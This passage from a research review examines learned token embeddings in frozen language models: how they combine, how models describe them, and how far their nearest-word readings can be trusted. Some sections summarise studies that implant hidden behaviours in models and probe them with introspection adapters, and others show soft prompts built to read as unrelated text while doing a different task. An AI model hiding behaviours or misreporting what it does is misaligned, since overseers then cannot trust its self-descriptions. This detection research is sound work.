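| Both, with separate tokens for each task | 0.747 | 0.761 |

Tokens trained for one task were nearly useless for the other, and tokens shared between the two tasks did worse at each than tokens trained for that task alone. The tokens trained on images had an accuracy of 0.108 on the yes-or-no task, far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so they probably stopped the model from answering yes or no at all.

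A model's abilities to understand a learned concept and to generate pictures of it don't always compete. *UniCTokens* (2025) reports that as understanding improved, so did the pictures. But understanding got worse during the training stage devoted to generation, and recovered only in the next stage.

Research on model internals suggests a possible reason for the split. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts a model's features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that steering works when the model's representation of a concept aligns with its output tokens. Across 24 concept families, a measure of this alignment correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Steering towards a continent could raise the target's probability by 0.77, while steering on whether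 a number is odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01. A new word trained on recognition may connect to features that help the model read a text but have little influence on what it writes. Nobody has yet shown this for the words of Africa and Holmes.

### Three words trained together

To test whether new words can be combined, Hewitt and colleagues trained three at once. "Short" stood for shorter answers, "numerical" for answers with more digits, and "likely" for answers that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer. The concepts are hard to satisfy together because shorter answers tend to contain fewer numbers.

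The researchers asked Gemini to edit its answers to be shorter or more numerical, and found "likely" answers by sampling many times. When an answer met several criteria, they also added training requests for that combination. This gave 289 examples for "short" with "likely", but only 60 for all three concepts. They compared the trained words with few-shot prompting, which puts five examples in the prompt and trains nothing. They scored both methods by the harmonic mean of the success rates on the requested concepts.

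| Requested | Few-shot prompting | Trained words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.922 | 0.736 |
| Numerical | 0.977 | 0.969 |
| Likely | 0.281 | 0.667 |
| Short and numerical | 0.570 | 0.548 |
| Short and likely | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.195 | 0.370 |
| All three | 0.387 | 0.482 |

The trained words did better than few-shot prompting only when the request included "likely", a concept that five examples barely conveyed. Few-shot prompts for "short" produced "likely" answers 52% of the time, more often than few-shot prompts for "likely" did. When all three concepts were requested, 67% of answers were "likely" with the trained words, compared with 24% with few-shot prompting. But only 47% were "numerical" with the trained words, compared with 87% with few-shot prompting.

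The new word for "likely" might just mean "short", since short answers are often "likely" too. Hewitt and colleagues reject this because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for "numerical" and "likely" together. However, only 24% of the answers to that request were "likely". When they asked for "likely" alone, 67% were "likely" and 63% were short. The word's effect seems to depend heavily on making answers short, but not entirely, because many more answers were "likely" than short when they asked for "short", "numerical" and "likely" together.

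Every combination in this experiment also appeared in training. Success therefore doesn't show that the frozen model can combine new words by itself.

### New wordings and negation

Five of Hewitt and colleagues' earlier words, which they had trained separately and with a single wording, provide a better test of that. The words closed 101% of the gap on the training wording, 75% on other wordings, and 52% when a prompt combined two of the concepts. Training on sixteen wordings raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. Some of the extra wordings joined the new word to the ordinary word "natural", which may have helped with combinations.

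For requests with "not", the researchers subtracted the gap closed from 100%, so a model unaffected by the request would score 100%. The words trained on a single wording scored 76%, which means that asking for a "not [new word]" answer still moved the model 24% of the way towards the concept. Plain requests in new wordings moved it 75% of the way, so "not" removed roughly two thirds of the effect. The frozen model evidently applied "not" to a word trained without negated requests, but only partly. Training with negated requests raised the score to 89%, although the test then used wordings from the training set.

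Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tested negation on a word that had never appeared in an instruction. They took 20 paragraphs that define hallucinations (fluent answers with no basis in fact) and replaced every mention of the term with a new token. They trained the token's embedding to predict this text, then used the system prompt to tell Llama 3.1 8B to generate or not to generate the new word.

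On 1,000 factual questions, the model hallucinated 28.7% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the new word, 31.2% when the prompt asked for it, and 21.9% when the prompt forbade it. Forbidding it also reduced correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often without getting better at telling which of its answers were wrong. Forbidding "hallucinations" in plain English had a similar effect. So training on text about a concept can carry over to behaviour, at least weakly, and the new word can work with an ordinary "do not".

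### A trained "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a new token to combine behaviours. They first trained one token for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French, in capitals or in 10 to 50 words. For each behaviour, they gave the frozen model an English instruction and recorded its next-token distributions. They then replaced the instruction with the token and trained the token to reproduce those distributions. The tokens' content thus comes from instructions the model could already follow.

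Next, they froze these tokens and trained an "and" token to go between two of them, again by imitating the model's response to the English instructions. They added a penalty that keeps the new embedding at right angles to those of the behaviours, so that it doesn't copy one of them. They trained "and" on pairs drawn from 11 behaviours. The other four, including German and answers of 70 to 90 words, had their own tokens but weren't used to train "and".

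The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every request in combinations that "and" had not met:

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Behaviour tokens with nothing between them | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Behaviour tokens with the trained "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Trained "and" plus English instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

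Even with nothing between the tokens, the model produced both behaviours 62.1% of the time, so much of the ability to combine them was already in the frozen weights. The trained "and" added about 15 percentage points for pairs and 26 for triples. It can't have done this by storing a list of pairs, since it hadn't seen these combinations in training. But the new behaviours were similar to the old ones. German, for example, was new, but training had already included Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

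The advantage over English instructions also depends on the model. On Llama and Gemma models, the trained "and" was sometimes slightly worse than the English instructions, with 37.4% against 39.9% for pairs on Gemma3-4B.

Radevski and colleagues then added a different kind of behaviour, answering in the data format JSON, and asked Qwen3-14B for four behaviours at once. Accuracy was 53.5% with the trained "and" and 64.4% with English instructions. With the trained "and", the best and worst orders of the same four tokens differed in accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points. Order should not matter with an ordinary "and", since "in French and in capitals" means the same as "in capitals and in French".

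## Asking the model what its new word means

A model that acts on a new word might also be able to explain it. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what its new words meant and got "self-verbalisations", their term for the model's own descriptions of the words in ordinary language.

The training examples never describe what the new word means. The word for wrong answers appears only in the request "Give me a [new word] answer", which is followed by a wrong answer. So if Gemma can generate a description that relates the word to being incorrect, the frozen layers must link the new embedding to English words for the same idea. That would be good evidence that training connected the word to a concept already represented in Gemma. But language models also generate fluent replies to questions they can't answer, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that a self-verbalisation may be unrelated to the word or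 made up.

### The prompt and the questionnaire

To ask for synonyms, the researchers first write "Before you answer, give a list of 5 synonyms for [new word]." The next sentence, which they sometimes leave out, is "I'm trying to understand your behavior". They then add the sentence from training, "Give me a [new word] answer", so that the word appears in the setting where Gemma learned it. Finally, they write the start of Gemma's reply, "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for [new word]:", and Gemma continues from there.

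This forced opening makes Gemma comply with the request without hinting at any particular synonym. It also works around the fact that Gemma can take the new word as input but can't output it. For the word trained on long answers, Gemma's list included "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous".

The prompt contains both a question about the behaviour and the sentence from training that requests it, so Gemma's reply may describe the behaviour, display it, or do both.

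Single words can't say very much, so Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire. It has four requests, each with its own forced opening:

| Request | Forced opening of the reply |
|---|---|
| Give five synonyms | "Okay, here's a list of 5 synonyms for [new word]:" |
| Describe what [new word] responses are | "Okay, [new word] responses are characterized by" |
| Describe the sentiment of the coming answer | "Okay, I'll use a very [new word] tone that" |
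| Give an instruction that would cause the behaviour | "Here's an instruction that would cause my behavior:" |

Each request comes in three versions, for a total of twelve questions. One version has no explanation, one adds "I am trying to understand your behavior", and one adds "I am trying to understand you as a language model".

The replies vary widely in accuracy. For the wrong-answer word, one reply comes close, describing such responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Another describes a tone that is "both friendly and helpful". A third contains an instruction to play a philosophical chatbot called Zenith, who writes 500 to 700 words at a time.

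Gemini 2.5 Flash then read all twelve replies, along with Gemma's replies to almost the same questions without the new word, and condensed them into one instruction. For the wrong-answer word, the instruction was to be either enthusiastic and slightly confused or brief and unhelpful, to answer with random words or strings of characters, and to include misspellings. The "long verbalization" that Hewitt and colleagues test is Gemini's summary of what Gemma wrote.

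### Plug-in evaluation

Hewitt and colleagues check a description by substituting it for the new word in the prompt and measuring whether Gemma still behaves the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. A synonym fits into the original request, as in "Give me a precise answer", and the long description serves as an instruction. The score is the gap closed, calculated as it was for the new words themselves.

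| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | −1% | 24% | 39% | 36% |
| Short text | 36% | 58% | 110% | 105% |
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% | 103% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% | 103% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% | 95% |
| Wrong answer | 13% | 24% | 127% | 103% |
| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% | 92% |

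On average, the long descriptions do nearly as well as the new words. The synonyms do much worse, and their averages are raised by one success on the single-sentence concept, where asking for "a statement answer" cut Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 7.0. Without that concept, the first synonyms average only 15%. The best synonyms average 31%, but this overstates how well synonyms work, because the researchers could identify the best of five to ten candidates only after scoring them all.

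A synonym can score low without being wrong. "Detailed" and "comprehensive" are reasonable descriptions of a long answer, but asking for them made Gemma's answers slightly shorter, at 733 and 767 words against the usual 778. Presumably Gemma's usual answers are already detailed and comprehensive, so the request changes little.

### The word "lack"

The idea of plugging descriptions back in came from an accident. In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on single-sentence answers. They initialized it from a word with little meaning and used the plain likelihood loss. When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "negation", "void" and similar words.

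The researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise", and according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, they first took "lack" for a negative result. They then added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. Asked for a tiramisu recipe with this addition, Gemma wrote "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap.

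The same request worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning an ordinary word that affects a model as the new word does, although people see no link in meaning. They also checked whether "lack" shared a token with any real synonym, such as "laconic", and found that it did not.

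The shorter answers seem to depend on the word "lack" rather than on having any odd word in that sentence, although only two other words were compared. Their later experiments happen to include a control for this. Gemma gave "record" as another synonym for a single-sentence word, but asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences, close to the default. "Citation" only reduced it to 37.1.

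It is less certain that the synonym is really "machine-only". Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of what "lack" means, and a person asked to guess what "a lack answer" is might well guess an answer with something missing. The synonym may also have transferred to Gemini partly because Google made both models.

The story is still evidence about what was in the model before the new word was trained. "Lack" is an ordinary token, and nobody changed its embedding for this experiment, so its effect on length must come from the existing weights in both Gemma and Gemini. The new word led the researchers to this effect, which would be real even if Gemma's list of synonyms had been a lucky guess.

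Luck is hard to rule out, because Gemma gave quite different synonyms for another word trained for the same concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained this single-sentence word for their main experiment with a different loss, and they used a different prompt to ask for synonyms. Gemma listed "statement", "declaration", "record", "text" and "citation", none of which has anything to do with absence.

### Describing a behaviour and displaying it

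The word for frequent use of "like" is the clearest failure. The word itself closes 103% of the gap, but its long description closes only 32%, and even that figure may overstate how much Gemma could explain.

When asked what [new word] responses are, Gemma wrote about "a focus on individual elements" and about breaking ideas into their smallest parts. It never mentioned using "like" often, but it used the word constantly in its answer, as in "I'm, like, responding this way, you know?" Gemini's summary then recommended frequent use of fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini got this from the style of Gemma's answer rather than from Gemma's description of itself.

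The published replies suggest that the same thing happened with flattery, where the long description scored 100%. Gemma's three direct descriptions of flattering responses were badly off. In one, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal, and in the other two it described a playful way of not quite answering the question. Some replies about sentiment came closer, with a promise of "playful admiration". But the replies were also full of compliments. Gemma included "You're simply the best" in a list of synonyms and called a question about its behaviour "a fantastic and insightful inquiry!" Anyone who read the twelve replies could see that Gemma was flattering the reader, regardless of how it described the responses. Gemini's summary begins with an instruction to compliment the user.

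If a summariser works from the displayed behaviour, its description of the new word is an outside observer's report, which can be completely accurate even if the model has described nothing.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, also had to separate describing a behaviour from displaying it. They trained a small LoRA correction that makes a fine-tuned model report its hidden habits. The method strengthens the model's internal direction for the habit while it answers questions about itself. On its own, this could make a model with a hidden habit of answering in French reply in French instead of saying in English that it sometimes does so. To prevent this, they wrote 168 pairs of texts in which one text mentions a trait in plain English and the other displays it. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds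 of text and penalised the model for moving too far towards display. Hewitt and colleagues used no such safeguard, and they prompted the model to display the behaviour.

### Why a working description may still be wrong

The 127% for wrong answers suggests that the description and the new word have different effects. Answers with the new word score 7.8 out of 10 for wrongness, close to the training examples, while answers with the description score 9.3. The training examples came from a request for answers that were "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect", but the description calls for random words and strings of characters. Such answers score high because they are not correct, though they are wrong in a different way from a false statement about, say, how to get promoted.

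The refusal word shows something similar. Its training examples decline to answer and make up an excuse. Gemini's description of the word is of a rigid, procedural persona that gives vague or truncated replies and odd symbols, with no mention of excuses. The description still closes 76% of the gap, presumably because such replies are also unhelpful.

Answers can differ even when the percentages are close. The short-text word scores 105% and its description 110%, but the word produces answers of 54.0 words and the description produces answers of 22.6 words, less than half as long.

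Plug-in evaluation therefore shows that a description is enough to produce a measured behaviour, but not that it gives the word's meaning, because very different instructions can have the same effect on one score. For example, asking for "an identical answer" closed more than half of the gap for short text, but nobody would conclude that the short-text word means "identical". A stricter test would use the description to predict something not yet measured about the word. For instance, the single-sentence word makes Gemma terse as well as brief, so a good description should produce the terseness too. "Lack" passes that test in the tiramisu example.

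The strongest evidence for self-verbalisation comes from the later single-sentence word. Gemma explicitly described its responses as "single, complete sentences", and the summary kept this at the start. The description cut the answers to 2.1 sentences, compared with 1.9 for the word itself.

### Echoes of the starting word

Each of Hewitt and colleagues' new embeddings began as a copy of "accurate" or "single". Set beside these starting words, some of the synonyms look less mysterious:

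| Concept | Starting word | Some of Gemma's synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, verbatim |
| Long text | accurate | extensive, lengthy, prolific, voluminous |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single, alone |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique, individual |
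| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, component, unit |
| Wrong answer | single | small, tiny, little, mini |

"Solitary", "lone" and "isolated" are ordinary human synonyms for "single", not strange machine synonyms for frequent "like". The short-text list even contains "accurate" itself. The questionnaire replies fit the same pattern. In one, Gemma follows its synonyms for the "like" word with "let's talk about the concept of 'single'". In another, it illustrates the single-sentence word with an example of an "accurate" answer.

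This is a suspicion that the published tables raise, and Hewitt and colleagues don't test it. But it is easy to see how it could happen. Write the trained embedding as

e = e₀ + d

where e₀ is the copy of "single" and d is everything that training has added. The loss depends only on the answers that follow "Give me a [new word] answer". Training makes d whatever it needs to be for those answers to improve, and nothing in the loss rewards the embedding for no longer looking like "single" when someone asks for synonyms. The frozen layers might respond to d when they write an answer and to e₀ when they write a list of synonyms.

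The scores for "like" are consistent with this. Asking Gemma for "a single answer" closes only 5% of the gap and asking for "a lone answer" closes 1%, so the synonyms don't capture what makes the word work.

For short text, the starting word, "accurate", already closes 27% of the gap by itself, so the new word had that effect before training began. "Exact" closes 36%, which is not much more. If Gemma's synonyms for the short-text word are really synonyms for "accurate", their plug-in scores may show mainly that asking for accuracy makes Gemma briefer.

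The suspicion doesn't apply to all the words. "Lengthy" and "voluminous" describe long text well and are unrelated to "accurate". The flattery list is ambiguous, since "unique" is close to "single" but "unrivaled" is something a flatterer would say. "Small" and "tiny" have no obvious connection with either wrong answers or "single".

Park and colleagues started their new words from "general" and trained them on Mistral 7B. For the word that stands for answers a schoolchild could understand, Mistral gave the synonyms "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". For the word that stands for short answers, it gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". None of these resembles "general", which is some evidence that the synonyms don't just reflect the starting word. "Momentary" and "fleeting" refer to shortness in time, which the training examples had nothing to do with, so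 the new word seems to have become attached to Mistral's wider concept of shortness. Park and colleagues used near-opposites as the rejected answers instead of the model's default answers, which may have moved these embeddings further from their start. They mention only a few synonyms, though, so we can't tell how typical these were.

When asked about the schoolchild word, Mistral also made up two words of its own, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone", which accurately describes the schoolchild word. Park and colleagues guess that these were failed attempts to write the new word, since they hadn't blocked Mistral from generating it but almost none of their training text used it in an answer.

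### One-word answers from three models

Africa and Holmes tested the suspicion much more directly. They asked each frozen model what their word for reckless sports advice means, what an English synonym for it would be, and which English word is closest to it. The word's embedding had started as a copy of the embedding of "thing". They collected 30 one-word answers to each question, 90 per model, and then asked the same questions about an untrained copy of "thing".

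| Model | Most frequent answers for the copied token | Most frequent answers for the trained word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | object 77, item 8, entity 4 | imbalance 24, slight 6, risky 4, wrong 4, careless 3, negligence 3 |
| Gemma | object 90 | understand 30, lied 19, succeed 14, lie 4, occurred 3 |
| OLMo | object 58, entity 27, item 5 | entity 20, object 16, thing 8, unknown 7, meta 6 |

OLMo gives much the same answers for the trained word as for the copied token, and describes the starting word, "thing". The trained embedding also still points in a similar direction to the embedding for "thing", with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same direction.

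Yet the OLMo word, like the others, let the model tell reckless answers from safe ones almost perfectly, so its embedding had captured the concept. An embedding can therefore contain what a model needs to recognise a behaviour even when the model, asked what the new word means, describes the word the embedding was copied from. The suspicion about Gemma's "solitary" and "exact" depends on this being possible, and the copied token confirms that it happened in OLMo.

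Gemma fails in another way. Its answers have moved well away from "object", so training has changed what the model associates with the word, but "understand", "lied" and "succeed" have nothing to do with dangerous sports. This Gemma is newer than the one Hewitt and colleagues used and has 31 billion weights rather than 4 billion, so size alone doesn't make the descriptions faithful.

Qwen's answers include "risky", "careless" and "negligence", which do describe the trait and make up 10 of the 90. But a researcher who didn't know the training data would have seen "imbalance" at the top of the list and might have guessed almost anything. Although the three models had the same kind of training and the same questions, a good description of one word from one model is a poor guide to what to expect from another.

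"Careless" also shows the limits of plug-in evaluation. When Africa and Holmes typed "Give a careless answer" into the original Qwen model, the danger score of its sports advice rose to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained word, alone in the system prompt, had made reckless answers only slightly more likely. The two results were measured differently, but they suggest that the description produces the behaviour more strongly than the trained word does. The description works because of what "careless" already means to Qwen.

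### Other tests of models' descriptions of themselves

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a similar result for ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained to show a behaviour could afterwards describe it, even though the training text never did. For example, a model trained to prefer gambles to safe rewards called itself risk-seeking. Hewitt and colleagues note that these descriptions were mostly structured, or came from measuring the probability of a word the researchers had chosen beforehand, such as "risky". Gemma had to generate the wording of its description itself, which is harder.

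One vector seems to be enough for the effect. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments, training a single steering vector only on examples of the behaviour. They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model correctly described its learned behaviour in all its answers about gambling and 87% of those about insecure code. A new word's embedding is also a single vector, but it enters at the input rather than halfway through the model.

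The model could produce that result without using any knowledge of its own behaviour. A vector that makes everything to do with risk more likely would make the model pick gambles and also answer "risk" when offered "risk" or "safety". In support of this explanation, the vectors for gambling and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other gave correct self-descriptions only 10 to 22% of the time. There was no sign of a shared mechanism for self-description.

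If new words work in the same way, self-verbalisation should succeed when English has a word for the concept and the trained embedding makes that word more likely. Brevity and risk meet these conditions, but a habit of saying "like" does not, because the habit has no name that would become more likely along with it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* asks a related question, whether self-verbalisation is rarer for tasks less tied to particular words, and says that nobody yet knows when it works.

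Tests from 2026 had mixed results on how accurately models describe themselves more generally. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings moved back after further training repaired the models.

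Open-ended questions about specific habits get much worse results. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviours in Qwen3 models of three sizes and asked the models to describe anything unusual about themselves. The models' answers named the implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better. A LoRA correction trained on many other models with known behaviours raised the rate to 77.3% in the largest model, which has 14 billion weights. The information was evidently available inside the models even when their answers left it out.

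Training a model to report on itself can produce false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried such an adapter on seven hidden behaviours, and its success ranged from perfect to zero. In more than 95% of the failures, the model confidently reported another behaviour that it didn't have. The forced openings in Hewitt and colleagues' questionnaire can lead to the same kind of error, since the model has to continue "[new word] responses are characterized by" with something.

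*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about their habits with human ratings of their writing. The average correlation was only 0.09, though verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40. For responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). In Hewitt and colleagues' tests of flattery, refusal and wrongness, Gemini both writes the descriptions and rates the answers, so a high score could partly reflect what language models have in common.

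The most useful idea for testing new words, from Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), is to compare a model's predictions about itself with other predictions made from the same information. They asked twelve model set-ups to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" with the same information did at least as well, at 0.28. A model given the record of its own past behaviour predicted the rest of its behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model with the same record reached 0.28.

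The same check would work for a new word. Gemini could read Gemma's ordinary answers to requests containing the word, but none of its answers about what the word means, and write an instruction to produce similar answers. If that instruction closed at least 83% of the gap, the twelve questions to Gemma would have added nothing that an observer couldn't learn from its ordinary answers.

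## Reading the learned vector directly

Reading a new word's meaning directly from its trained embedding would be convenient, because models often describe their new words badly when asked.

### The nearest ordinary words

The usual method is to find the ordinary tokens whose embeddings are most similar to the trained one. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

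cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To read a new word, a researcher calculates the cosine similarity between its vector and every row of the embedding matrix, then looks at the tokens with the highest values.

Suppose each embedding had only three numbers. A new word starts as a copy of "thing", at (4, 0, 3), and training moves it to (4, 3, 3), a vector of length 5.83. The ordinary words below all have length 5.

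| Word | Embedding | Cosine with the new word |
|---|---|---|
| thing | (4, 0, 3) | 25 / (5 × 5.83) = 0.86 |
| risk | (0, 5, 0) | 15 / (5 × 5.83) = 0.51 |
| table | (0, −3, 4) | 3 / (5 × 5.83) = 0.10 |

Training added (0, 3, 0), which points exactly towards "risk", but the nearest word to the learned vector is still "thing". In an example this simple, the researcher could find the direction of the change by subtracting the starting row before looking for neighbours.

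Lester and colleagues read their soft prompts this way and found that the five nearest neighbours of a trained vector were closely related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The neighbours of random vectors were not related in this way. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, often had neighbours such as "science" and "engineering". The words for the possible answers were also neighbours of vectors that had not started from them, so training had probably moved those vectors towards them. If a vector had started from an answer word, that word often stayed among its neighbours, which may only mean that the vector hadn't moved far. The neighbours did not form a readable instruction when read in sequence.

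### Prompts that read as something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading nearest neighbours can be. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also chose 62 unrelated texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. For each task and text, they trained a prompt to solve the task while staying close to the text:

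loss = task loss + 0.01 × (average squared distance from the text's embeddings)

Each prompt had one vector per token of the text, initialized to that token's embedding. After training, the researchers replaced each vector with its nearest token (by dot product rather than cosine) and measured how many words matched the text.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt kept near unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
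|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Question types | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The prompts read almost exactly like texts unrelated to the task, yet they lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. One prompt read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but it sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy.

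Khashabi and colleagues also wrote correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts to stay near them. These prompts lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, roughly the same as prompts trained to stay near unrelated texts.

Part of the explanation is that there are infinitely many possible vectors but a limited number of tokens, so all the vectors in a region around each token give the same reading. The model's layers can respond very differently to vectors within that region, but the reading doesn't show those differences.

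This proves that misleading prompts exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because the experiment used a loss designed to keep the prompts near the text. The method also worked less well on short prompts. Prompts of only four vectors that stayed accurate had a word overlap below 60%, and a new word is a single vector. The method worked better on larger models, where the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. Researchers have trained new words on models with up to 32 billion weights, and the experiment doesn't show whether one vector in a large model can mislead in the same way.

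### Replacing the vector with its neighbour

Plug-in evaluation works for nearest neighbours too, with the nearest word in the vector's place.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, require a reading to be faithful, meaning it captures what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning people can understand it. By their account, nearest-token readings of soft prompts fail both requirements because the tokens are gibberish and using them as a prompt loses all of the gain from training.

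Patel and colleagues then tried building prompts from real tokens, with an extra reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. On film reviews, the best five-token prompt without this reward was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. Adding a small reward produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", with 71%. They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. That seems too strong for an experiment on small models, especially as the second prompt is no easier to understand than the first.

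*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trains one to three tokens to help a frozen vision-language model find objects in pictures. The tokens start as copies of a blank space, and after training their nearest text tokens are still close to that starting point. On pictures of lacrosse, the model's detection score was 14.2 without the trained tokens, 24.0 with them, and 17.6 when the researchers replaced them with their nearest text tokens.

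On six of eight datasets, the replacements beat the untouched model and kept about a third of the gain. On the other two, they did worse than no extra tokens, which lowers the share kept across all eight to about a quarter. Some of the gain they kept may come just from having an extra token in the prompt.

In the same paper, the researchers trained prompts of ten vectors to make a small model add or multiply the numbers it was given. The prompts worked on 86 to 100% of new examples. But all 40 vectors, from four separate prompts, had the same nearest neighbour, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the nearest neighbour couldn't be used to tell addition prompts from multiplication prompts. Asking the model about a prompt on its own also produced nonsense, but when the question included a list of numbers, as in training, the model often named the right operation.

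The result also depends on which dictionary is searched for the nearest matches. In another test, the researchers removed the object's name from the request, so that the trained tokens had to stand in for it. The nearest text tokens still stayed close to the starting point, but the nearest image patches (the small squares into which the model divides a picture) showed the right object, which a search through words alone would have missed.

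### Translating vectors into sentences

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, have the model describe a soft prompt in words instead of matching its vectors to single tokens. They run the model on the soft prompt, copy the prompt's activations at one layer, and insert them into a second prompt that lists descriptions of other tasks. The model then continues the list. For a prompt trained to sort news stories, it produced "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", which is nearly right. Prompts that performed better on their tasks also gave more accurate descriptions.

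Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, point out that most choices of layer produce nonsense with this method. To find a good pair of layers, they had to try 1,024 combinations and compare the results with the correct descriptions, which nobody has for a word whose meaning is unknown.

They instead trained a translator, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that takes a soft prompt's vectors as input and writes an instruction. They trained it on soft prompts for 539 tasks, each paired with its written instructions, and tested it on tasks it had not seen. When they used its translations as prompts, the model's answers scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with about 0.70 for the soft prompts. The translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for the method of Ramati and colleagues.

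The 32% figure may understate the translator's ability, because the tasks' own written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. The soft prompts must have contained something that the instructions left out, perhaps the exact form of the answers. But the translator can also produce fluent text that is completely wrong, as when it translated a prompt for rating film reviews as an instruction to sort invitations from requests for retweets.

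A good translation shows that the vector contains information about the task, but not whether the model had that information before training. The translator also learns from descriptions that people wrote, so it is least likely to help with a concept that people have no words for.

### Where the trained rows ended up

Africa and Holmes compared their trained rows with a sample of 5,000 ordinary tokens. On OLMo, the rows stayed close to their starting word, "thing", with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80. They were closer to their nearest ordinary token than 94 to 98% of the sampled tokens were to theirs. On Qwen and Gemma, the rows moved away from "thing". Gemma's rows ended up farther from their nearest ordinary token than 66 to 78% of the sampled tokens were from theirs, and for Qwen the share ranged from 19 to 97%. But when Africa and Holmes compared one trained row from each model, the nearest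 ordinary token was still "thing" in all three cases.

The nearest-neighbour reading gives "thing" for words that let these models tell reckless advice from safe advice. Asking Qwen was more informative, since its answers included "risky" and "careless".

The OLMo row looks like a natural case of waywardness in a single vector. It started at "thing", and nothing in the loss required it to stay there. A cosine of 0.77 also leaves room for other content, since the part of the vector at right angles to "thing" has √(1 − 0.77²) = 0.64 times the vector's full length. Whatever distinguishes the new word from "thing" is mostly in that part, which the reading discards.

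### The model's state before and after fine-tuning

Africa and Holmes also measured what the new word does inside the model. They used it as the entire system prompt and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, averaged over the middle third of the layers. They did the same for about 1,040 ordinary system prompts, most of them random single tokens. They then calculated how unusual the new word's state was:

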